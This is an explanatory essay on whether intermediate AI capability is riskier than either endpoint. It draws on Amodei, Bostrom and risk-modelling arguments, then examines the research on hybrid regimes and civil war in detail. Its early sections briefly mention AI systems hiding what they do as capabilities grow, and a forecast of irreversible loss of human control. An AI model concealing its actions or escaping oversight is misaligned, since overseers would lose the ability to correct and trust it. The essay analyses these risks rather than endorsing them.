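# Are intermediate stages of AI capability more dangerous than either endpoint?

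## What would it mean for the middle to be the most dangerous part?

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect the most dangerous years to fall between today's AI and mature AI. They reason that weak AI can do only limited harm, and that a society that has lived with very advanced AI for a long time will probably have learned to control it. In between, AI is already powerful, existing institutions are losing control of it, and their replacements are not yet widely accepted.

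The best-known recent statement of the idea is *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. It opens with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer says she would ask an alien civilisation how it survived its "technological adolescence" without destroying itself. Amodei believes humanity is entering a similar "rite of passage", and finds it "deeply unclear" whether its social and political systems are mature enough for the power they are about to receive.

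Amodei's essay defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it could be as little as one or two years away. Some of the dangers he describes come from the transition itself. He argues that hidden faults from training are especially likely to show as AI systems go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, because the range of things they can do, including hiding what they do, widens sharply at that point. He also warns that AI could remove an existing protection against biological attacks by giving the skill to make a biological weapon to people who want to use one. Today, the few people with that skill seldom want to.

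*Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, calls the period in which AI modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks "make-or-break". Part of its reasoning is hopeful, since people would get to practise managing systems smarter than themselves before those systems were utterly beyond them. The question here is when disaster is most likely, and a period can matter a great deal without being the one in which that is true.

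### Takeoff and its endpoints

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, whether it takes months or decades. Forecasts of its length vary widely. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a definition from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which takeoff begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group expects this to take a year and a half if nobody slows it down. *Intermediate Superintelligence* forecasts years, if not decades.

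The intermediate stage is broader than takeoff. It covers the whole period in which AI can do much of the work that matters but neither the technology nor its governance has settled. It can begin before takeoff and continue after it ends. Amodei allows for this in a footnote, where he writes that even if powerful AI is technically only a year or two away, many of its effects on society may take a few years longer.

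The two endpoints are weak AI under existing institutions and very advanced AI under settled ones. Each endpoint involves both the capability of AI and the state of government. These won't necessarily change together, though much loose talk about "the middle" assumes they will.

### Three scales

It helps to distinguish three scales: capability, or what AI can do; authority, or how many decisions people have handed over to it; and how settled and accepted the governing institutions are.

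An AI system can be in the middle of the range for capability without being in the middle for authority. A laboratory might let an extremely capable model do nothing but answer test questions, which gives it almost no authority, while a welfare office might let a mediocre program decide claims without review. People also hand authority to AI faster in some professions than in others. Amodei reports that by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI, but it doesn't follow that judges or generals were doing anything similar.

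Institutions are the most likely to lag. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. If everything sped up equally, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and history would otherwise run as before. But people and legislatures do not speed up. A fairer version, they suggest, keeps the century at its full length but lets everyone be awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a follow-up essay from later in 2026, Amodei similarly complains that in the several years the US Congress can take to pass a law, AI can go from a toy to the full "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

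On the institutional scale, the unsettled period has to fall in the middle, because today's institutions are fairly settled and those at the far endpoint are settled by definition. That period need not fall in the middle of the capability scale. Showing that unsettled years are dangerous therefore doesn't, by itself, show anything about AI of intermediate capability. If legislatures are slow enough, the most unsettled years could coincide with the most capable systems, and the danger would then peak at the top of the capability scale.

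### Hazard and total risk

"Most dangerous" is also ambiguous. It can refer to hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe begins, given that none has begun yet. It can also refer to total risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe begins at any time during a period. Total risk depends on both the hazard and the length of the period, so the two meanings can give opposite answers.

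Suppose the hazard is a constant *h* per year. The world gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *n* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*n*. The total risk over *n* years is what remains:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If the hazard changes from year to year, the total risk is 1 minus the product of the yearly chances of survival. Economists usually work in continuous time, where the hazards add up to a cumulative hazard *H* and the total risk is 1 − e^(−*H*). In Gan's example, a 1 percent monthly hazard lasts for a year. *H* is then 0.12, but the total risk is about 11 percent rather than 12, because a world that has already failed cannot fail again.

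A cumulative risk can also be converted into a monthly hazard. In a worked example that Gan uses, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of irreversibly losing human control at 75 percent over a full-speed takeoff. If the hazard is constant over 18 months, it is a little over 7 percent a month. The 75 percent is the group's judgment, and nobody has a way to measure it.

The numbers in the following table are invented, and serve only to show how hazard and length interact.

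| Period | Hazard per year (invented) | Length (invented) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short middle | 3% | 2 years | about 6% |
| Long middle | 3% | 10 years | about 26% |
| Later period | 0.2% | 100 years | about 18% |

The middle has fifteen times the hazard of the later period in every case, but if it lasts only two years, it carries a third as much total risk as the century that follows. The 18 percent risk for that century applies only to a world that has reached the later period. With these figures, the middle carries more total risk than the century once it lasts more than about six and a half years. So the middle can have the highest hazard without carrying the most total risk, and anyone who calls it the most dangerous part should say which they mean.

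The later period will also, one hopes, last longer than a century. At 0.2 percent a year, its total risk reaches 63 percent after five hundred years. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who study the idea that humanity is living through a once-in-history "time of perils", state in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the chance of surviving for good depends on the area under the curve of hazard over time. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, makes that area grow without limit, so catastrophe eventually becomes certain. A far endpoint that is safe indefinitely therefore needs a hazard that falls towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

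### State risk and transition risk

Unlike the hazard discussed so far, some dangers do not accumulate over time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the two kinds in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* briefly defines each. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk comes from moving to a new condition and generally does not depend on how long the move takes. Bostrom called this "step risk"; "transition risk" is Toby Ord's term, from *The Precipice*, as *a simple model of agi deployment risk* notes.

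*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares the choice about AI to a heart patient's choice about bypass surgery. Each day without the operation carries a small risk of death, and these risks accumulate. The operation carries a much larger risk, but the patient takes it only once.

A high annual hazard in the middle may mean that the middle is a bad place to be, or only that the crossing is quick. If the 6 percent in the first row of the table is all transition risk, which humanity incurs by crossing at any speed, the hazard is 3 percent a year for a two-year crossing and about 0.6 percent a year for a ten-year crossing. The total is 6 percent either way. If it is all state risk, the 3 percent applies every year, and a ten-year crossing carries a total risk of 26 percent.

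AI almost certainly involves both state and step hazards. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single moment of launch, only a long run of advances and deployments, so Gan splits the hazard in two. Having a model of a given capability in the world creates a state hazard, which accrues per month. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, creates a step hazard, which accrues per unit of capability gained. During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless researchers use the time to make the models safer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which developers who delay know more about safety when they reach each level of capability but spend more months there.

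The assumption that the total risk is the same however fast AI passes through the intermediate stages is a strong one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax it by letting the hazard rate vary with the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate and halves the time, so the total risk is unchanged. If it is greater than 1, running risky experiments in parallel is more dangerous than running them in sequence, and faster progress increases the total risk, at least before any change in policy. The slowness of human decisions that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is a reason to suspect that faster progress does increase the total risk, though not a way to estimate by how much.

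### What has to be true

If the middle of a scale is the most dangerous part, risk follows an inverted U. It is low at the first endpoint, rises to a peak in between, and falls to a low level again by the second.

It is easier to believe that risk rises as AI becomes more capable than that it later falls. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good. They are about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 10 this century from AI whose goals conflict with human ones. These are one philosopher's judgments, but the gap is so wide that the low-capability endpoint would look comparatively safe even if they were badly off.

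Bostrom likewise rated the risks of waiting without advanced AI as low compared with the risk from AI itself. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his 2014 book, records an objection based on the absence of visible alien civilisations among some 10^22 stars, which suggests that something stops nearly all of them from spreading. That obstacle is probably not runaway AI, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised space would be as visible as they would have been. If the obstacle is still ahead of us, it may be some other danger that arrives before advanced AI, which would make the first endpoint worse than it looks. Nobody knows whether it is ahead of us, and the objection is much weaker if it is behind us, for instance in the origin of life.

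It is harder to show that the danger later falls. If it rises with capability and stays high, the middle is only the start of a long dangerous period. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives a reason to expect a fall, which is that a superintelligent AI with good aims could remove most other risks. It also mentions that risk could stop accumulating because the catastrophe has already happened. An unshakeable tyranny would also leave little further risk at the highest levels of capability. To avoid mistaking such cases for safety, we have to count the lock-in of a terrible order, one that is practically impossible to reverse, as a catastrophe in its own right.

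*The Adolescence of Technology* argues at length that danger rises with capability, but it supports the later fall less well than its title implies. The case for the fall rests largely on the metaphor, since adolescents usually grow up, and on a hope that trustworthy AI will help prevent later problems, which Amodei says is not guaranteed. The follow-up essay describes future systems that resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft and might need stricter rules than today's models. That suggests danger is still rising, and the essay doesn't indicate when it would start to fall. Other writers propose mechanisms, such as a safety tax (the extra effort of making a system safe as well as capable) that is highest at intermediate capability, but whether risk actually falls afterwards needs separate evidence.

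There is no direct evidence yet, because humanity goes through these stages of AI capability only once and has not finished. Political scientists have been able to test a similar claim about civil war. States that are partly democratic, or are changing regime, appear to fall into civil war more often than settled democracies or settled dictatorships. Researchers can estimate the hazard itself because they have data on whether a war began in each country in each year. They have also had to ask whether the danger comes from being partly democratic or from changing regime, which is close to Bostrom's distinction between state and transition risk.

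## Are half-democratic states more prone to civil war?

Most of the early studies that found half-democratic states more prone to civil war measured democracy with the Polity index. The Center for Systemic Peace's *The Polity Project* describes it as a 21-point yearly score, from −10 for a hereditary monarchy to +10 for a consolidated democracy. It covers every independent state with more than half a million people from 1800 to 2018.

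The project's coders separately rate how a country chooses its chief executive, what limits the executive faces, and how freely people can compete for political influence. These ratings give a country up to ten points for democratic features and up to ten for autocratic ones, and its Polity score is the first total minus the second. Limits on the executive carry the most weight, contributing up to four of the ten democracy points.

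Countries at +6 or above count as democracies and those at −6 or below as autocracies. Those from −5 to +5 are "anocracies", which political scientists now more often call hybrid regimes because they mix democratic and autocratic institutions. The Center also puts three special cases in this band: countries under foreign occupation, countries whose central government has collapsed, and countries changing from one set of institutions to another.

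Countries can get the same middle Polity score for very different reasons. The Center for Systemic Peace codes the United States at 0 from January 2025. The country gets three democracy points for competitive elections and one for factional politics, but these are canceled out by three autocracy points for an executive with unlimited authority and one for restricted competition. Experts often challenge Polity codings, as the Center acknowledges, but this kind of calculation is typical. A country with a hereditary ruler, a strong legislature that keeps the ruler in check, and a public with little freedom to oppose either could also score 0.

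### Grievance and opportunity

The idea that the middle is dangerous is much older than the index. In his 1856 history of the fall of the French monarchy, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that a bad government is usually in most danger when it begins to reform. He argued that people endure an abuse while it seems inevitable but find it intolerable once they can imagine life without it.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued more broadly, in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), that "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability". Schools, cities and newspapers bring new groups into politics. If this happens faster than parties and legislatures can make room for them, the result is frustration, and often coups and revolts. Huntington was replying to what Fukuyama (2011), in *Samuel Huntington's Legacy*, calls the "sunny view that all good things went together".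 Many American scholars held this view in the 1950s and expected growth, education and better government to arrive together.

Part of Huntington's evidence was that instability was most common in countries with intermediate literacy rates. Of 23 countries where between 25 and 60 percent of people could read, 22 were unstable, compared with 5 of 23 above 90 percent and 3 of 6 below 10 percent. The evidence that the least literate countries were more stable than the middle group therefore rested on three stable countries. Another comparison gave average instability scores of 268 for modern countries, 472 for those in transition and 420 for traditional ones. Huntington explained the small gap between the last two by saying that virtually all the "traditional" countries had already begun to modernise. If he was right, he had almost no examples of the traditional societies that his theory said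 were stable. He was also measuring modernisation rather than democracy, and a partly modernised country can have any kind of government.

The usual explanation for why half-democratic states would be more prone to civil war is that their people have both a grievance and the opportunity to act on it. A harsh dictatorship gives people plenty to resent but arrests anyone who tries to organise. A full democracy lets people organise freely, but it also lets them vote the government out, so they have less reason to take up arms. A hybrid regime represses people enough to anger them but is open enough to let them meet, publish and recruit.

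This explanation works only if rebellion needs both opportunity and grievance. Suppose openness *x* runs from 0 to 1, opportunity equals *x*, and grievance equals 1 − *x*. If the danger is their product, *x*(1 − *x*), it is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. If each were dangerous on its own and the two dangers added up, the total would be *x* + (1 − *x*) = 1 everywhere, and the middle would be no worse than the ends. Showing that one danger falls as another rises is therefore not enough to show that the middle is the most dangerous.

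### Estimating the hump

*Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (Hegre, Gates and colleagues, 2001) is the standard early test of the idea. It examines whether intermediate regimes are in themselves more prone to civil war, or only seem so because many of them have just changed. The study covers 152 countries. Its main analysis uses the 63 civil wars that began between 1946 and 1992, and a longer analysis goes back to 1816.

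They used a Cox model, a method that medical researchers developed to study how long patients survive. It treats each country's hazard of civil war as a background hazard, which all countries share at a given date, multiplied by a factor that depends on the country's own characteristics:

hazard of country *i* at time *t* = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

The *x*'s are characteristics such as the country's democracy score, and the *b*'s are coefficients that the researchers estimate. Each time a war begins, the model compares the country where it began with every other country at risk that day. The chance that the war would begin in that country rather than another is the country's factor divided by the sum of the factors for all countries at risk. If three countries are at risk and their factors are 4, 1 and 1, the first has a chance of 4/6, or two in three. The estimated coefficients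 are the ones that make the actual sequence of wars most likely.

The background hazard *h*₀ cancels out of this comparison, so a worldwide wave of wars that raises the hazard for every country at once doesn't distort the results. But it also means that the results are ratios, which show how much more dangerous one kind of regime is than another but not how dangerous either is in absolute terms. The 63 onsets in 47 years amount to between one and two new civil wars a year worldwide.

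Hegre and colleagues included both the democracy score *D* and its square so that the risk could peak in the middle. The exponent then contains *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*D*². The squared term is zero at a score of 0 and 100 times *b*₂ at −10 and +10, so a negative *b*₂ lowers the risk at both ends and has no effect at 0. This produces an inverted U if the peak, at −*b*₁/(2*b*₂), falls well inside the scale. Otherwise, a rising curve flattens out or a falling one gets steeper.

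For example, if *b*₁ is zero and a country at 0 has four times the risk of one at +10, then *b*₂ is −(ln 4)/100, or about −0.014, and a country at +5 has about 2.8 times the risk of one at +10. A squared term gives a smooth, symmetrical hill like this one, so it cannot show a sudden jump in risk at one kind of regime, even if there is one.

Hegre and colleagues found that the risk of civil war was highest at intermediate levels of democracy. An intermediate regime had about four times the risk of a consistent democracy, and this held for intermediate regimes that had been in place long enough to stabilize.

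Regime change added a separate danger, whichever direction the change took. It multiplied the risk of civil war by 3.55 on the day after the change, by 1.89 after a year and by 1.02 after six years. These figures all follow from one coefficient, 1.27, and a rule that the effect halves every year:

- the day after: e^1.27 ≈ 3.55
- after one year: e^(1.27/2) = e^0.635 ≈ 1.89
- after six years: e^(1.27/64) ≈ e^0.02 ≈ 1.02

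The two effects multiply. When a long-established autocracy became a new semi-democracy, its risk of civil war rose almost ninefold. The change itself accounted for a factor of 3.55, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for moving from the autocratic end of the scale to the middle. Settled autocracies had a lower risk than semi-democracies but a higher risk than democracies.

These estimates also allow a rough comparison between a state risk and a transition risk. The extra risk from a single regime change, added up over all the years that follow, equals about 2.6 years of the new regime's ordinary risk. A settled hybrid regime has four times a democracy's risk every year, so if a country stays hybrid for decades, most of its extra risk comes from being hybrid. If it passes through the hybrid stage in two or three years, the regime change adds more risk than the time spent as a hybrid.

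Few hybrid regimes last for decades, however. Hegre and colleagues found that they were the shortest-lived of the three types and that democracies lasted longest. They concluded that durable democracy is the most likely end of the process, and that it brings a more stable peace than autocracy does. Because hybrid regimes are so short-lived, many of them have changed recently, which makes it hard to separate the danger of being a hybrid regime from the danger of recent change. Later researchers have disagreed about how much each contributes to the risk.

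### Forecasting instability

Nine years later, *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) described a model for forecasting which stable countries would be in serious trouble two years ahead. The Political Instability Task Force, a group funded by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), developed the model. It covers civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes", which are mostly sharp falls from democracy towards dictatorship but include the collapse of a state. By this definition, 141 episodes of instability began between 1955 and 2003, in only 1.9 percent of roughly 7,500 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year).

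Because these events are so rare, the researchers used another method from medicine, the case-control study. They matched each of 117 onsets of instability with three countries from the same region that stayed stable. If an African country became unstable in 1969, they picked three African countries that were stable from at least 1965 to 1971 and compared all four as they were in 1967.

They also gave up the 21-point scale, because countries can score in the middle of it for very different reasons. Instead, they sorted regimes into five categories based on how a country chooses its chief executive and how people compete in politics, both of which Polity's coders rate.

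A full autocracy, such as North Korea or Saudi Arabia, has no real contest for the top office and suppresses political participation. A partial autocracy allows one of the two but not both. Singapore holds elections but tightly controls participation, while Jordan allows a good deal of participation but no real contest for the top office. Partial democracies choose their leaders in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully free and fair, or participation is not fully open and well organised. The researchers split partial democracies into those with and without factionalism. Full democracies have free elections and open, well-established participation.

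Polity's coders record factionalism when blocs regularly compete to favour their own members at the expense of any common agenda, often along ethnic lines. Thailand before its 2006 coup is one example. Strong disagreement between parties is not enough to count. *Societal-System Analytics and the Problem of Factionalism in Emerging (and Declining) Democracies* (Marshall and Cole, 2023) reviewed every factional period since 1955 and found that nearly two-thirds led to an onset of instability.

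The table gives the odds of trouble two years later, relative to a full autocracy and adjusted for infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring states and official discrimination against minorities.

| Regime type | All instability | Civil war | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full autocracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 7.0 | 17.3 |
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 36.9 | 28.5 | 157 |
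| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.2 |
| Full democracy | 2.7* | 1.7* | 3.5* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from full autocracy.

The usual summary, that factional partial democracies have over 30 times the odds of instability, is correct for instability of all kinds. For civil war alone, the odds ratio is 28.5, and it is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 7 to 118. Goldstone and colleagues also ran their model on a slightly different set of 64 civil wars and 184 stable cases, to compare it with an older model. In that set, the odds ratio for factional partial democracies was 17.1, while the ratio for partial democracies without factionalism rose to 7.7 and became statistically significant. Hybrid regimes of every kind still have higher odds of civil war than full autocracies, but the claim that only factional partial democracies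 and partial autocracies are especially prone to it looks fragile.

Odds are also easy to misread as risks. If a full autocracy had a 1 percent chance of instability, multiplying its odds by 36.9 would give a chance of about 27 percent, not 37. The two measures are close only when both chances are small.

The five categories suggest a somewhat different explanation from grievance and opportunity. Goldstone and colleagues argue that most states have people with grievances, and that a united and competent government can defeat any insurgency. They think rebels succeed when leaders are too divided to respond, which is why factionalism matters so much. But under Polity's rules, a fully institutionalised autocracy cannot be coded as factional, because repression stops the blocs from acting openly. Marshall and Cole think factionalism is often latent in such countries and appears quickly when repression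 weakens. If so, the full autocracies in the table are not free of factions, and their low odds come from suppressing them. James Vreeland raised a more serious objection, that coders partly infer factionalism from political violence, which would make the predictor partly a measure of the outcome.

The model correctly identified 80.3 percent of the onsets and 81.8 percent of the stable cases two years ahead, and was still about 75 percent accurate with data four years old. Income, inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports added nothing significant once the model included regime type. The researchers concluded that institutions matter more than economics, although infant mortality, which is much higher in poor countries, remained a strong predictor.

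Goldstone and colleagues tested the model on the whole world from 1995 to 2004, each time estimating it only from earlier years, and flagged the fifth of countries with the highest risk. They caught 18 of the 21 onsets but also flagged 233 country-years in which no onset followed. Only about 7 percent of the warnings were right, so an accuracy of 80 percent does not mean that 80 percent of the warnings came true. The model was still very good at sorting countries by risk, since the onset rate among unflagged countries was 0.3 percent. But the researchers had chosen the variables and categories after looking at most of that decade, so the test was not quite a forecast. Later work found that the model's accuracy peaked in those same years.

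### The finding reaches the public

*How Civil Wars Start* (Walter, 2022), a *New York Times* bestseller, brought this research to a wide audience and warned that the United States was at growing risk of civil war. Barbara Walter, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had joined the Task Force in 2017. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *A New Civil War in America?*, she named two warning signs: a country is an anocracy, and its people form parties along racial, ethnic or religious lines to shut everyone else out of power. The CIA may not legally study the United States, so she applied the model to it on her own.

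The United States counted as half-democratic by only one point. The Center for Systemic Peace lowered its score to +5 at the end of 2020, when a democracy needed +6, and raised it back to +8 for 2021. The score fell to 0 three years after Walter's book. On the Task Force's record, even a country that met both of Walter's conditions would be much more likely than not to stay stable over the following two years.

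Walter's version also combines two claims that Hegre and colleagues had tried to separate: that the middle of the scale is dangerous, and that moving along it is dangerous. Walter (2022) says in *Book Talk* that the countries most at risk are those moving rapidly from one end of the spectrum to the other, and gives Iraq after the American invasion of 2003 as an example. A review of the book in the magazine *America* treats movement itself as the best predictor, regardless of the score or direction.

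Walter's example of a country that has remained an anocracy is Singapore, which she told Dameron in *How Do Civil Wars Happen?* is the longest-running one. Almost everyone votes there, the same party always wins, and there has been no civil war. But one country is weak evidence that remaining an anocracy is safe, because civil wars are so rare. Even with a 2 percent risk every year, a country would have a better than one in three chance of going fifty years without one.

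## Does the civil war finding survive better measurement?

Most of the early evidence relies on the Polity index, which partly records political violence. James Vreeland (2008), in *The effect of political regime on civil war*, argued that the inverted U comes from this overlap. If coders change a country's score because its politics has turned violent, a link between the score and civil war may not reflect the country's institutions at all.

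### Violence inside the index

Two of Polity's components describe political participation. One rates how freely groups compete for influence, and the other how far settled rules govern that competition. Both have had a category for factional politics, which Polity's 1989 handbook defined as "intense, hostile, and frequently violent" competition. In extreme cases, according to the handbook, this could mean rival governments and civil war. The category is also in the middle of the scale. Marshall and Cole describe the competition rating as having five steps, from "repressed" (1) to "competitive" (5), with "factional" at 3.

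A hypothetical democracy scores +7, including +2 for fairly open participation, and a hypothetical one-party state scores −7, including −4 for repressed participation. When armed rivalry breaks out in both, the coders change both countries' participation to "factional". That category earns one democratic point and one autocratic point, which cancel out, so the democracy drops to +5 and the one-party state rises to −3. Both now count as hybrid regimes, although neither has changed how it chooses its leader or what limits the leader faces.

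Suppose there are 100 such democracies, 100 such one-party states and no real hybrid regimes. Five countries in each group are about to have a civil war, so institutions make no difference to the risk. Ten countries in each group already have violent factions, and four of the five that are about to have a civil war are among those ten. This invented example shows how the coding alone can produce an inverted U.

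| How coders treat factional violence | Autocracies that go to war | Hybrid regimes that go to war | Democracies that go to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 5 of 100 (5%) | no such regimes | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| They score it as factional participation | 1 of 90 (1%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 1 of 90 (1%) |

Hegre and colleagues had themselves warned of this problem. When Vreeland removed the two participation components from the index, the relationship between mid-range scores and civil war disappeared. He concluded that the original finding reflects a "less provocative" link between political violence and civil war.

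The objection also weakens the most striking result of Goldstone and colleagues, whose model gave by far the highest odds of civil war to partial democracies with factionalism. They measured regimes two years before each war, which helps only if the violence had not already started. Marshall and Cole explain that the Political Instability Task Force counts a conflict as a war only if it causes more than 1,000 battle deaths, so a smaller insurgency could lead to a country being labeled factional several years before the fighting grew into a war. The model can still be useful for forecasting, because early violence is a useful warning, but this is a serious problem for testing whether half-democratic institutions cause wars.

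However, the two components Vreeland removed also cover people's freedom to organise and compete. The grievance-and-opportunity explanation attributes the danger to how much of this freedom people have, so an index without those components can hardly test it. A fairer test needs a measure of this freedom that excludes violence.

Polity's score of 0 for collapsed states creates a related problem, because war often causes the collapse. Gleditsch and Ruggeri (2010), in *Political opportunity structures, democracy, and civil war*, treated these states separately in data on independent countries from 1946 to 2004. They estimated that the odds of a new armed conflict were about 18 times as high in a collapsed state as in a full autocracy. Scoring collapsed states 0 therefore exaggerates the danger in the middle of the scale, but even after separating them, Gleditsch and Ruggeri at first found an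 inverted U with a peak just above 0.

### Partial freedoms and clean elections

The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) made a fairer test possible. It measures more than 350 features of political systems separately, and usually asks five experts on each country to assess the features that require judgment. Krishnarajan, Møller and colleagues used these data in *Democracy, Democratization, and Civil War* (2016) to re-examine the inverted U for 1946 to 2010. They counted any new conflict between a government and a rebel group that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year, and controlled for income, population and the time since the last conflict.

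They found the inverted U again with V-Dem's overall index of electoral democracy. They then examined its five components separately: clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression, the right to vote, and whether voters choose the executive. The last two could not confirm or rule out an inverted U, because since 1945 most countries have either fully met these formal requirements or not met them at all, which leaves few in the middle.

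The other three components gave different results. Countries with partial freedom of association or expression had a higher risk of conflict than countries with very little or a great deal. Countries with cleaner elections had steadily lower risk, except at the very bottom of the scale. So the curve came from partial freedom of association and expression, with little or no contribution from partly clean elections.

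Vreeland's objection does not explain this curve, because neither freedom measure includes an indicator of violence. But Krishnarajan and colleagues found the problem he described when they examined seven of the nine indicators in the clean elections measure. Only the two that record violence, electoral violence and government intimidation of the opposition, showed an inverted U. Conflict was markedly more likely where intimidation was occasional than where it was systematic. The risk of conflict barely changed with voter registration, voting irregularities or the independence of election officials. It was slightly lower where there was less vote buying, and it fell most with the first improvements in the competence of election officials.

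This result fits the grievance-and-opportunity explanation better than the original Polity result did, because the danger appears where people are partly free to organise. But Krishnarajan and colleagues used few control variables and had no measure of state strength. V-Dem's experts also score past years with some knowledge of what happened next, which may bias their scores for governments that later faced rebellions.

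Bartusevičius and Skaaning (2016), in *Electoral democracy and civil war*, used a different measure of democracy and found that hybrid regimes did not have the highest risk of civil conflict worldwide. Their index ranks countries by how many requirements of electoral democracy they meet, taken in a fixed order. Skaaning was also one of the four researchers behind the V-Dem re-test, so the two studies probably disagree because of their measures rather than because they come from rival groups of researchers. An index built around elections would miss a danger that comes from partial freedom of speech and association.

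Other researchers have asked which institutions keep the peace, rather than how democratic a country is. Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2020), in *Which institutions matter?*, used V-Dem to separate two kinds of limit on leaders. "Vertical" constraints come from the population, chiefly through free and fair elections. "Horizontal" constraints come from other institutions, such as a capable parliament and independent courts. The study covered roughly 7,000 country-years in 167 countries, according to The World's *Checking democratic peace* (2021).

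Fjelde and colleagues found that both kinds of constraint are associated with a lower risk of civil war, especially horizontal constraints, but that the reduction is clear only in countries that have both. Without a capable parliament or independent courts, freer and fairer elections did not reduce the risk. The researchers explain this as a commitment problem. A government may promise to treat its opponents decently, but they have little reason to believe the promise if nothing can make the government keep it. According to The World, people who lose elections can wait for another chance at power only if they expect to keep their lives and property in the meantime.

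This result is compatible with the finding that cleaner elections go with steadily lower risk, because Krishnarajan and colleagues estimated an average across countries with strong courts and countries with weak ones. Average risk can fall as elections get cleaner even if elections do nothing in countries with weak courts. The result also means that two countries with the same overall score can face quite different risks. One may have fair elections and a government that ignores the courts, while the other has moderately fair elections and moderately strong courts.

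### Weak states and irregular leaders

Hybrid regimes may also have more civil wars because many of them have low state capacity, meaning their governments are less able to enforce decisions, raise revenue and deliver services. If such states are more likely both to become hybrid regimes and to face rebellions, hybrid regimes will look dangerous even if their form of government causes no wars.

Data on 142 countries from 1950 to 2014 support part of this explanation. V-Dem rates how far a country's population recognises the state's authority, and the average country scores 92 out of 100. In a model with the usual economic and geographic controls, an otherwise average country that scores 60 has a 5.6 percent chance of a new armed conflict in a given year. The chance is 2.7 percent at a score of 92 and 2.3 percent at 100.

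Once the model includes state capacity, whether the inverted U holds depends on the measure of democracy and the kind of conflict. With V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, the curve is no longer statistically significant for armed conflicts in general but remains significant for conflicts over control of the government. With Polity, it remains significant for both, and a country with a score of 0, the middle of the scale, has more than twice the odds of conflict of a country at either end. But those Polity scores still include the participation components, so the curve may partly reflect violence.

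State capacity also matters, because more democracy appears to go with more conflict only where the state is weak. At average capacity, the yearly chance of a conflict over control of the government is 1.9 percent in a full autocracy and 1.0 percent in a full democracy. When capacity falls to 80, the chances are 2.1 percent and 2.9 percent. These estimates assume a straight-line effect of democracy at each level of capacity, so they cannot show whether the effect is curved.

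The measure of state capacity has a problem like the one Vreeland found in Polity. If it records how many people accept the state's authority, it will fall as a rebellion gains support. The Dominican Republic's score fell from 94 in 1961 to 79 in 1964, the year before its civil war, and then to 36 during the war. Using the previous year's score excludes the 36 from the estimate but still includes the 79, so some of the apparent effect of a weak state may come from the early stages of the war.

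Gleditsch and Ruggeri looked for a sign of weakness that would be easier to observe. They used records of how leaders gained and lost power to find cases in which one leader left irregularly, for example in a coup, and another took over irregularly within a year. New armed conflicts began in 12 percent of the country-years with such a change in that year or the year before, and in less than 4 percent of the others. They left out changes that came after a conflict had begun.

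Gleditsch and Ruggeri use Ethiopia as an example. A group of Marxist officers known as the Derg overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in September 1974 and then fought among themselves. Rivals killed the first two heads of state who followed him. Several rebel groups already existed, but the recorded civil war began only in January 1976, while the new rulers were still struggling for control. Gleditsch and Ruggeri think the rebels saw the turmoil as an opportunity.

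The added risk of conflict under a leader who took power irregularly also fades with time. At first, such a leader is almost three times as likely to face a new conflict as one who took power regularly. After about five and a half years, the estimates no longer show a clear difference between the two. Irregular leaders who last more than fifteen years have a lower estimated risk than leaders who entered regularly, presumably because ruling that long shows that their position is strong.

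In the main model, a recent irregular change of leader roughly doubles the odds of conflict. To see what this does to the inverted U, compare the estimated odds at the most dangerous Polity score with the odds at each end:

| Gleditsch and Ruggeri's model | Most dangerous score | Compared with full autocracy | Compared with full democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without irregular changes of leader or flags for violent participation | just above 0 | about 2.7 times | about 2.7 times |
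| With both added | about −2.5 | about 1.5 times | about 3 times |

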